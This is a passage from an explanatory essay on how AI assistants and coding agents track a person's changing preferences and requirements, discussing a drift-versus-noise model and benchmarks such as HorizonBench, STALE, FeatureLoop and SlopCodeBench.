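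| Fraction of the gap closed (r) | Lag | Error from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best r is about 0.16. A system that always adopts her latest answer has almost no lag, but its typical error is nearly three times as large as at the best r, because it responds to every change in her mood.

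If her preference drifts twice as fast, the best r rises to about 0.24, but the typical error rises only to about 0.14. A system that doesn't detect the faster drift and keeps r at 0.16 has an error of about 0.15. When r is small, the lowest possible error is roughly proportional to v^(1/3) × σ^(2/3), so it grows much more slowly than the drift.

The same formula suggests that asking clearer questions reduces error more than asking more often. If the system asks twice as often, her preference drifts half as far between answers, and the lowest typical error falls from 0.11 to about 0.085. If it instead asks clearer questions that halve the noise, the error falls to about 0.07. Asking more often also helps less than the formula implies if the answers share the same noise, as when she answers two questions in the same bad mood. The advantage of clearer questions supports Keswani and colleagues'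 proposal to collect people's reasons along with their choices, if the reasons make the choices easier to interpret.

A system could remove the lag while a preference changes at a steady rate. If Ingrid's preference rises by 0.01 every week, the system can learn the trend and add 0.01 to its estimate each week without waiting for her answer. This stops working when the trend changes. A forecaster who in 2022 had extended the average rise in support for same-sex marriage would have expected about 78% in 2026, which is 13 points too high. A forecast that kept the 2022 figure would have been 6 points too high.

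### Changes that arrive all at once

A new law, or the vets' decision to start home visits, can make a design wrong overnight. If such changes arrive at random, once every τ weeks on average, the chance that at least one arrives while a system spends T weeks on a design is

1 − e^(−T/τ)

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a change arrives every 20 weeks on average. A design that takes 26 weeks will be out of date on delivery about 73% of the time, compared with about 10% for one that takes two weeks.

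A fast builder has a large advantage here only because the changes are frequent. If they came every 260 weeks, or about five years, the 26-week design would also be out of date only about 10% of the time. The result depends on the ratio T/τ, just as the lag behind a steady drift depends on v/r, so speed alone doesn't show whether a system can keep up. A slow system may be adequate for values that hardly change in four years, while a much faster one may fail with a client who changes her mind every afternoon.

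Once the tool is in use, T has to include the time it takes to detect a change as well as the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose changes still arrive every 20 weeks, and the system takes four weeks to detect one and a week to rebuild the tool. The probability that the tool is out of date at a random moment is then 1 − e^(−5/20), or about 22%. Cutting the rebuild to ten minutes reduces this only to about 18%. Keeping the one-week rebuild but detecting each change in a week reduces it to about 10%.

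## How well AI assistants notice that a person has changed

An assistant that works with Ingrid for months will often have evidence in their conversations that what she wants has changed. It can use that evidence by rereading the whole history, retrieving parts of it, keeping notes and updating them, or being trained on the history.

### Four ways to update on one person

The simplest method is rereading, in which the system puts every past conversation into the model's context in date order, followed by the new request. Nothing is left out, but the model has more text to process with every month of use. In HorizonBench, the test for which Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people, six months of conversation average about 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the length of a 400-page book. An assistant that reread all this for 20 requests a day would process more than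 three million tokens a day for one person. Rereading typically fails when the model follows an old statement even though the context also contains evidence against it.

Retrieval costs much less to run. The system stores each exchange separately, compares them all with the new request, and gives the model only the closest matches, perhaps five or ten. It may compare them by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Both methods find text that resembles the request, so if Ingrid asks for help with the summer rota, the system will find older conversations about rotas but may miss the one in which she mentioned that a vet was expecting a baby.

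In a system that keeps notes, a language model reads each conversation as it comes in and adds, rewrites or deletes entries in a file, which it later reads instead of the conversations. The system has to process every conversation, including those that never matter again, and the notes can omit something important or fill up with clutter. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such systems on real conversations. One of them, EverMemOS, found 93% of the facts about users that human annotators had recorded, but only 5% of its entries matched anything in the annotators' records.

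Some systems keep part of their notes as numbers. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) proposes tracking five features of style, such as tone and length, with two averages for each. One average covers only the last few turns, and the other changes slowly. If a user's liking for long answers drops from 0.8 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then after five turns a five-turn average is 0.2, while an average that moves a tenth of the way toward the new value each turn is still 0.55. A large gap between the two signals a change. The method needs little computation and smooths out passing moods. However, it measures length and information density from the assistant's own replies, so an assistant that habitually writes long answers will generate evidence that its user likes them.

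The personal models that Gwern Branwen proposes would update their weights by training on each user's conversations and corrections, instead of rereading saved text. But the training adds to the cost, old preferences are hard to remove, and someone has to keep checking the model as it changes.

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, compared the methods that leave the weights alone. Their synthetic conversations include facts that the user later revises, and a judging model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the scores on revised facts, averaged over four models that were small or are now old:

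| Length of conversation | Whole history | Retrieval | Retrieval, notes and recent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Rereading the conversation did worst, and its scores fell as the conversations grew longer. At 10 million tokens no model could hold the whole conversation, so each read only the most recent part that fit. Retrieval's scores held steady, probably because a revised fact tends to resemble a question about it. But no method scored above 0.06 at spotting and reconciling contradictory statements.

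### When nobody states the change

HorizonBench tests a harder case, in which the assistant has to work out how an event in the user's life changed her preferences. The November 2026 version contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. A program records each user's preferences and the links between them, and language models use that record to write six months of conversations, about 4,300 turns per user. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences to clearly different values. The user mentions the event in a short conversation but doesn't say what she now prefers.

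In September, after a breakup, a simulated user named Mei Ling Chen tells the assistant that she finds stories and imagery comforting. By December she has had a fire at her restaurant and won a heritage award, and she prefers step-by-step plans, according to the program's record. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies, including a story about her triumph, a three-step plan, some quick tips and an invitation to breathe together. The plan is the right answer, and the story matches her old preference.

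Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

The way the team selected questions explains much of this. Of the 45,006 questions they generated, they kept only the 9.4% that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. Random guessing would have left about 33% (0.8⁵), so the wording must often have given the answer away. Removing those questions makes the test depend on the history, but the right answers that remain tend to be ones a model is unlikely to choose. The 52.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use. When the team also kept questions that only three or four of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

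When the models answered wrongly, they tended to choose the reply that fit the outdated preference. That reply would account for 25% of errors if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, but its share was higher for all 25 models and averaged 29.2%. All 25 models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

These effects are small, and the lean towards the old preference varies widely depending on which model generated the questions. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of the errors on the 981 questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, but 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the two other models, about what evenly spread errors would produce. Claude Opus 4.5 also got only 54.8% right when the preference hadn't changed, compared with 51.3% when it had, so most of its errors need some explanation other than a failure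 to update.

### Remembering and inferring

A follow-up with two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gives better evidence about what goes wrong. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference, which typically left about 5,300 tokens. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states her current preference. In a third, the model read the shortened history, wrote up to 400 words of notes, and answered from those notes.

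| What the model answers from | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Shortening the history didn't help, which suggests that the models weren't losing track of things in the longer one. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. A version of that sentence that didn't name the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what she wants now are separate abilities.

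The added sentence may also have helped by telling the model which feature of the replies matters, as the five replies differ in only one, such as how the advice is structured. Testing a sentence that named the feature without giving its new value would have shown how much of the gain came from this hint. Astra still chose wrongly about half the time after reading the added sentence, so poor inference can't be its only problem.

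People could usually infer the user's new preference. After reading her old preference and what she had said about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new one in 52 of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose among five named preferences, while the models had to recognise the preferences in five replies. When Astra and Argon read single replies without any history, they identified the intended preference only about 82% of the time. A reader who matched the annotators at inference and the models at recognising replies would score about 71% (0.87 × 0.82) if the two kinds of error were independent. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed, Argon scored 76.2% with the full history, so some of its errors on the remaining questions may be due to unclear wording or answer choices.

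A larger doubt is whether the simulated users change as real people do. A language model generated each person's response to each event, so a high score means agreeing with that model about how people react. In another example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. A real executive might still want the discussions. Most events in the survey of real people produced no such change, so an assistant that changed its manner after every promotion would usually be wrong. About three quarters of the simulated conversations also involve emotional support, storytelling or romance, which have little in common with designing a booking tool.

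Retrieval worked well for revised facts in Tavakoli and colleagues' test, but here all five models tested became less accurate on changed preferences when they received ten retrieved turns instead of the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 9 to 12 points, depending on the retrieval method. A conversation about a life event such as a fire or a diagnosis doesn't look much like a request for encouragement, and keyword search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of the questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from random selection.

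Notes have a related weakness because the model has to recognise what an event implies when it writes them, possibly weeks before a question makes the event relevant. Astra and Argon had instructions to record any preference that changed and why, but both did worse with their notes than with the conversations themselves. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0, a widely used memory system (19.9%), as with the full history (19.3%).

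### Acting on what has changed

An assistant can recognise that a belief about a user is out of date and still fail to act on the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with 400 scenarios. Each scenario hides two statements in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, and the later one undermines the earlier one without contradicting it outright. In some scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change to one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

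For each scenario, the team asked directly whether the old belief still held, asked a question that took it for granted, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation. For the cyclist, the ordinary request was for a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 managed 15.7%. The table compares Gemini with CUPMEM, a prototype memory system that the team built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini:

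| Test | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, knock-on effect | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Question that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but went along with the belief when a question assumed it. Going along with it may sometimes be reasonable. If Ingrid asks for a maintenance plan "since I cycle every day", her latest message is evidence that her leg has healed, and an assistant that insisted she was still injured could be relying on outdated information.

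Memory systems can retrieve the new evidence and still answer incorrectly. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems, retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions but got more than half of those wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often retrieved the matching old entry but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The store therefore kept both old and new notes, with nothing to indicate which were current.

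When CUPMEM writes notes, it searches for old entries that each new piece of evidence could affect, including entries on other subjects. A language model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each entry or mark it as unknown. Later answers can use only entries that are still active. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, CUPMEM did much better at rejecting false assumptions than at handling ordinary requests, where Gemini remained ahead. CUPMEM's designers also wrote the test, though they fixed the system's categories in advance and independently of the ones used to generate the test scenarios.

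Every scenario contains a real change, so a system that always reports a change is not penalized. Some of the intended conclusions are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The system should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

Models look better on AlpsBench's updating task. Xiao and colleagues started from 2,500 real conversations between people and AI models. They gave each model a set of notes about a user and a new dialogue, and asked it to return the updated notes and say what it had kept, added or modified. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries it found. GPT-5.2 did best with 0.779, and three other models scored above 0.75.

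The team describes this as a performance ceiling, but two human annotators working independently matched each other at only 0.844. So the best model is already close to human agreement, at least on this measure, which gives credit for correct new entries as well as revised ones. GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the new dialogues, and only the earlier conversations were real.

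Like the other tests, AlpsBench found that implied information is harder for models to pick up. When Xiao and colleagues asked models to extract facts about users, GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the facts users had stated directly but 0.3% of those they had only implied. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger reasoner, found 54% of the stated facts and 47% of the implied ones. Because the gap was much smaller for the stronger model, this part of the problem looks temporary.

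### Would asking the user be enough?

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking the user what has changed. When Mei Ling mentions the fire, it could ask whether she wants a different kind of help from now on. None of the three tests includes a user who can answer such a question. Li and colleagues cite work by Bose and colleagues on learning a user's preferences through a few well-chosen questions, but that work concerns new users, whose old preferences can't mislead the system.

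HorizonBench gives a rough idea of how much it would help an assistant to ask a user what has changed and get a good answer. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, but Argon still missed 31% of the questions and Astra 51%, so an assistant would also have to apply the answer correctly. The added sentence always named the preference that the question tested, whereas an assistant would have to work out which preference to ask about.

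An assistant that relies on retrieval may not retrieve a life event when a relevant request arrives later, so it would do best to ask whether the user's preferences have changed when the user first mentions the event. But the user may not know yet. Li and colleagues point to research on projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. A new chief executive might sincerely say on her first day that nothing will change, then give a different answer two months later. The assistant would therefore have to ask again, and if life events change several preferences only about 15% of the time, most of these enquiries would find no large change.

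HorizonBench's generator records what each simulated user wants at every point, so researchers could use it to test directly whether asking questions helps assistants. They could let assistants ask a limited number of questions, have the simulated user answer from that record, and measure how much each question improved later replies. Researchers would still need to test with real people to learn how often they answer and how soon the questions annoy them.

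### Can assistants learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the problem lies in how models learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for tasks such as tidying transcripts. The models improved within a session, and their next suggestion was often good after he rewrote a poor paragraph himself. But they lost what they had learned about his preferences when the session ended, so he kept hiring people for the work.

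Patel doubts that written instructions can replace this kind of learning. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student a longer set of notes. He found a similar problem with summaries. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

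The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that existing tools could teach a model such preferences. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could save some and supply them at the start of every session. A user could also record the reason for an improvement in the code, so that the model would see it before undoing anything. Mowshowitz thought small add-on weights could help too, and was inclined to bet against Patel's 2032 date.

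Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, framed his reply in terms of memory. A commenter there took this to mean something close to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to what it reads while its weights stay the same. The commenter thought the two positions were compatible, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that training a model and using it are parts of one continuous process.

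In a comment on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that some extra training on Patel's own examples would solve Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody offered this as an easy-to-use feature. He thought models learned worse on the job than people because models needed more examples and were less reliable at judging whether their own work had gone well. He expected models to improve gradually on both.

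The HorizonBench results give each side some support. Argon scored 16 points lower when it worked from its own notes instead of the conversations, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. But the same model scored 11 points higher with one clear sentence about the new preference, so written text can convey a preference if somebody states it. Neither result covers skills such as video editing, where Patel's argument is strongest because good editors may be unable to describe what they have learned.

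By December 2025, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that this would be real progress, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. The memory products from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier do not change the model's weights, and systems that store memory in weights are still experimental.

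Training on each user's conversations wouldn't by itself fix the failure that HorizonBench measures. In her conversations, Mei Ling states her old preference, but what she says about the fire only implies that she now prefers step-by-step plans. Developers could instead train the shared model on many simulated lives to make it better at inferring how events change people's preferences. Li and colleagues released their generator partly for that purpose. A model that improved in this way could serve Ingrid better without having learned anything about her in particular.

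## How well coding agents follow requirements that change

Evaluations of personal assistants depend on somebody's judgement of what a user would now want. Researchers can get firmer evidence from software, because they can turn many requirements into tests, which are small programs that check whether the product behaves as required. For the rule "no vet has two appointments at once", a test would book the same vet twice for ten o'clock and check that the tool refuses the second booking. Tests are quick and easy to repeat, so Ingrid's system could run this one again right after adding home visits to check whether the change had broken the old rule.

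Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that error messages help locate a failure and that stored versions of the code often let other people reproduce it. But they warn that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. Tests also have the limit that Brooks saw in proofs, because they measure only how well a tool meets its specification, and a tool that meets it may still not suit Ingrid.

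The systems tested are coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and try out their own work.

### The same requirements, given in three ways

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 recent models on the 61 tasks in FeatureLoop. Each task extends one of 34 existing software projects in two to eight stages and is based on at least two requests that users had posted publicly. AI agents helped write the tests and a reference solution in separate workspaces, so that neither could be copied from the other. Each new test had to fail on the reference solution for the previous stage and pass on all the later ones. Human reviewers then checked every stage.

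One task concerns Excalidraw, a program for drawing diagrams, and has six stages:

1. When the user selects a shape, a "Grow" menu offers to create a connected shape or convert the existing one.
2. Creating a connected shape adds exactly one shape and one arrow, attached at both ends.
3. The arrow bends and follows when the user drags either shape.
4. Converting a shape keeps its text, style and arrows.
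5. The program offers blur effects, which also appear in exported images.
6. A shape can act as a mask that trims whatever lies above it to its outline, and this works together with blur and connected shapes.

The earlier requirements still apply at each stage. Feng and colleagues also distinguish new requests from corrections. For example, asking for arrows that follow a shape when it is dragged is a new request, while telling the agent that its arrow didn't move with the shape is a correction.

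Every model attempted every task in three ways. In the first, it received all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received them in stages and gave one response per stage. In the third, it also received up to two corrections at each stage. A separate AI model wrote the corrections based on the failed tests, describing at most two problems that a user could see. The next stage began even if problems remained. A run succeeded only if the final version met every requirement and the project's original features still worked.

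| Model | Everything at the start | In stages | In stages, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

In the last column, Astra leads by one task, with 44 against 43 for each of four other models. None of the 12 models is from Anthropic or Google.

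Agents do better in the table when the requirements come in stages, but this may be partly because they get more turns. Runs in stages used 12.1 million tokens on average, compared with 6.9 million for runs with everything at the start. For Astra, the figures were 8.2 million and 1.6 million. The agent also gets extra information in staged runs. The evaluators test the code before each request and leave out anything that already works, so the agent can infer which parts are still missing.

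A fairer comparison would give the agent all the requirements at the start, then prompt it to check its work and continue as many times as the staged version does. If the gap closed, the extra turns would explain it. If some of the gap remained, agents might benefit from concentrating on one requirement at a time, which would be a reason to reveal a finished plan in stages. Neither result would show that agents do better when a client changes her mind.

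### Repairs and breakages

When a request contained information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, the agent's first response met the new requirement 77.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for all later requirements. Agents were much worse at recovering from failure. Of the 733 stages that failed after the first response, only 113 (15.4%) worked completely after one or two corrections, 95 after the first and 18 more after the second.

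The 15.4% recovery rate partly reflects how Feng and colleagues count failures. A stage fails if any requirement introduced so far is unmet, so one unfixed early fault can make every later stage fail. Nearly half of the failed stages (354) came from nine TypeScript tasks, six of which have five or six stages. Agents recovered only 14 of those 354 stages, compared with 99 of the 379 failed stages (26%) in all other tasks.

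Agents received at least one correction in 363 of the 732 runs that allowed them, and about 100 of those 363 runs succeeded. The other 369 runs all succeeded, which is close to the 378 successes when no corrections were available. So the 12-point gain in the table seems to come from the corrections, but nearly three-quarters of the runs that needed one still failed.

Agents fixed a particular requirement in 91 cases, but in 19 of them, another requirement the user had already stated was still unmet when the corrections ran out.

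Later edits also broke requirements that had worked. Feng and colleagues followed 642 cases in which a requirement passed its tests and was tested again at a later stage, and 73 of them (11.4%) later failed. Astra kept all 57 of its working requirements, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In one task, Grok was changing a chat application called NextChat. It fixed the first stage after a correction, then introduced an error in the second stage that stopped the application from working properly. Over the remaining four stages it added profile, status and theme features without fixing the error, and it finished with one of six requirements met.

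A small chance of breaking each feature becomes a large chance of breaking at least one. If Ingrid's tool has 20 working features, and each independently has an 11.4% chance of breaking during the next few changes, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.886²⁰, or about 9%. Real breakages cluster, as they did in NextChat, so more than 9% of projects would have nothing broken and a few would have many broken features. Feng and colleagues report no results for human programmers on these tasks, so we can't tell whether a person taking over the same code would have broken less.

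### What an agent could have guessed

An agent that anticipated later requirements would need fewer follow-up requests. To find out how much an agent could have anticipated, Feng and colleagues examined all 147 groups of requirements that came after the first stage. Three coding agents drafted labels for each group based on what the earlier conversation revealed, and one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

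In 42 groups, earlier requests supported the general direction. In 16 of those, they also largely settled the exact behaviour, and building it early carried little risk. One example is the connected shape in Excalidraw, since the menu in the first stage already offers to create it. Another 85 groups, including the blur effects, depended on a new direction or on something the user had not yet revealed. The remaining 20 fell in between.

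Agents built the requirement before the user asked for it in 24.6% of the checks on those 16 groups, and in 1 of 956 checks on the 85. Better models could greatly improve the first figure, but they have little room to improve the second because the conversation didn't contain the information they would need. Even an agent that anticipated everything it reasonably could would have had to wait for the user in more than half of the cases.

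In another 25 groups, the direction was fairly clear but the details weren't, and a wrong guess would have done limited harm. Agents had built the right thing in advance in only 1.7% of the checks in these groups. Asking would probably work better than guessing here. If Ingrid's vets start mentioning farm calls, the assistant could ask whether appointments will always need a room.

These proportions may exaggerate how unpredictable a real client is. The team built each task by joining requests from different people in sequence, and 32 of the 147 groups had little in common with the previous request except the project. One task, for example, moves from checking server modules to formatting durations. A single client's requests would probably be more closely related. The labels also reflect only what an agent could learn from the project and the conversation, not what it might predict from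 other clients' records.

FeatureLoop can't show how people form new wants, because its requests were written in full before any agent began. Brooks would have expected a client to look at an agent's version of the Grow menu and decide they wanted something else, but nobody did that here.

### When a requirement is reversed

FeatureLoop also only adds requirements. None of its 61 tasks involves removing old behaviour without breaking what depends on it. A coding agent would have to do this when Ingrid's vets begin making home visits, because the system could no longer enforce the rule that every appointment needs a room.

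*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did test such reversals. It gave 13 agents 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, and each task includes at least one correction to earlier behaviour and one request that conflicts with it. To pass a round, the code must meet every requirement still in force. A task ends at the first failure, and all later rounds score zero. In the best of four attempts, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed an average of 54.0% of a task's rounds and GPT-5.5 passed 52.4%. Both models are older than the leading ones in FeatureLoop.

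In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that extended the program, 31.9% of requests that corrected it and 25.0% of requests that introduced a conflict. The differences shrank in later rounds, but only the more successful attempts reached those rounds. Some agents with middling results left old behaviour in the code after a later request had replaced it.

To separate the difficulty of a request from the state of the agent's code, Shen and colleagues also let each agent start each round from a reference solution to all the earlier rounds. Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds this way with a single attempt. Across all the agents, 57.0% of the rounds they had failed in their own code could be passed from the reference code. The shares were higher for corrections and conflicts, at 73.5% and 67.1%, so agents that failed to reverse a requirement in their own code could usually do it in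 the reference code.

That comparison probably makes the agents' own code look more harmful than it was. One failure ends the task, so the failed rounds may include many that an agent never reached. The engineers who wrote the reference code also wrote the later requests, so their code may suit those requests unusually well. Only three of the 26 tasks are mainly about a request that overturns a core assumption, which is too few to show much about how agents handle changes as deep as Ingrid's.

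Newer tests cover more kinds of change. *SWE-Shift* (2026) lists 12 that can happen while an agent is working, including a colleague's edits to the same code, a change to a public interface and a revised goal. When the goal is revised, the agent has to follow the new one and still meet any earlier requirements that remain in force. *DynaRev* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on the web. Its test writers must identify which earlier requirement each revision replaces, so that it is always clear which one is current. Clients seldom say this explicitly, and Ingrid would ask for home visits without adding that this cancels the rule about rooms.

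*SpecPath* (2026) compares histories of requests that end in the same requirements. Some histories get there directly, while others include requirements that the user later overrides or cancels. An agent that succeeds with the direct version but fails when requirements were overridden or cancelled along the way may have lost track of which ones still apply. The paper suggests that agents keep a ledger marking each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, and plan their edits from the active ones. The ledger resembles CUPMEM, the prototype memory that retires outdated notes about a user, but *SpecPath* offers it only as a hypothesis.

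A ledger would make a cancelled requirement harder to overlook, but the agent would still have to find where in the code the old rule about rooms takes effect.

### Living with earlier decisions

Most of FeatureLoop's starting code came from established projects, but an agent that builds Ingrid's tool will later have to extend its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 problems divided into 196 steps. The agent starts each problem with no code. At every later step, it sees the new specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

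In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for pieces of text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version may have to rewrite much of it at the second step. The first specification doesn't mention the later additions, so the agent has to choose a design that can accommodate changes it can't foresee.

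None of the 15 agents tested completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, produced the behaviour that the specification explicitly described in 66.8% of steps. It passed all of a step's new tests, including those for unusual inputs and errors, in 28.1% of steps. It passed both the new tests and every test from earlier steps in 14.8%.

The largest drop comes from details the agent had to work out for itself. Some of the rest comes from old mistakes, because a detail missed at the second step fails again at the third and fourth. The 14.8% is therefore weaker evidence that agents break their earlier work than it first appears.

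Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself deteriorated. They give each function, a named block of code that does one job, a "mass":

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Each choice between cases adds a path to a function. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and the four small ones have a combined mass of 4 × (3 × 5) = 60, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 67%. A programmer changing anything in the large function has to consider many cases at once.

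Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. The open-source code also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts over time. These projects provide a human baseline only for code structure, because their programmers did not work on the same 36 problems.

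Asking agents for cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow its deterioration. It also lowered the share of correct solutions by 2.3 percentage points. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, though later steps may have been harder anyway. If the pattern holds outside the test, each of Ingrid's new requests could take longer than the last, even when the requests are of similar size.

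*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes to existing projects. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent receives one version of a Python project and the notes describing the next release, and must make all the changes. The reference solutions edit 21 files on average. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 22.9%, compared with 72.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which each problem concerns a single issue.

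The size of the jobs may explain most of this gap. If a release contained five separate jobs and the model had a 72.8% chance of completing each, it would complete all five about 20% of the time (0.728⁵). The agent also receives the full description at the start, and nobody revises it. SWE-EVO therefore tests how agents handle a large change, as they would have to if Ingrid saved up a year of requests, but not whether they can follow a client who keeps changing her mind.

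### Misreading a change or mishandling it

An agent can fail because it misunderstood what the user wanted or because it understood but couldn't make the change work. Clearer requests and more questions would help prevent misunderstandings, but making the change work requires better engineering.

Feng and colleagues assigned a primary cause to each of the 263 runs that failed despite the chance of corrections. In 69, the agent's changes stopped the project from building or running. In 57, the agent wrote relevant code that the real product never used. In 39, the agent left different parts of the program with inconsistent records of the same thing, and in 13 it broke an earlier requirement without restoring it. These four causes account for 68% of the failures, and a better understanding of the request would probably have prevented few of them.

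Most of the others are harder to classify. In 70 runs, the agent changed the right part of the program but got the behaviour wrong, and in 13 it left out something stated in the request. Some of these must be misreadings. In a task on Socket.IO, a library for live communication between programs, GPT-6 Astra treated an object representing a worker process as if it were the process's ID number. Two corrections didn't fix this, though eight of the other 11 models completed the task.

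Agents did worse on requirements that followed naturally from earlier ones than on requirements that needed new information, which suggests that understanding requests was not their main difficulty. On the 16 groups that an agent could most easily have foreseen, the first response after the request succeeded only 50% of the time. Including cases in which agents had built the requirement in advance raises the figure to about 62%, still well below the 77.3% for requirements that needed new information. Sixteen groups is a small sample. They may also have been difficult to build, but that too would mean that agents found building the requirements harder than understanding them.

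When someone states a change clearly, the main bottleneck at present is carrying it out. Shen and colleagues' comparison supports this, since their agents could often follow the same request from a clean start. Le and colleagues provide some evidence against it, because the stronger models' failures more often came from misreading subtle release notes, while weaker models struggled with tools and syntax. Misreadings may account for a larger share of failures as agents get better at engineering. All of these tests stated the change in words, which the simulated users in HorizonBench did not do.

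Some of the engineering failures look avoidable. In 75.3% of the failed FeatureLoop runs, the agent either didn't check the route a user would take or tested a substitute for it. For example, Ingrid's system might write a new check for double bookings and test it only in isolation, while the receptionist's screen still calls the old check. It would quickly find the problem if it opened that screen and tried to book the same vet twice for the same time.

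On the nine FeatureLoop tasks that none of the 12 models completed, the most common cause of failure was inconsistent records. These accounted for 32.4% of failures, compared with 2.6% on the tasks that some models completed. In Ingrid's tool, the calendar, the reminders and the check for double bookings might each keep a separate record of an appointment's location. An agent could correctly interpret the requirement that home visits have no room, update the calendar, and still leave a reminder that sends a client to Room 2.

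## How developers change the rules a model follows

Even if a coding agent makes every change Ingrid asks for, the model inside her booking tool also follows rules that its developer wrote for all users. When the developer revises those rules, it faces Ingrid's problem on a larger scale, because a model that learned the old rules has to adopt the new ones. Mistakes here can affect everyone who uses the model, and Ingrid may not be able to correct them by adding a note to her tool's memory.

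### The published rules

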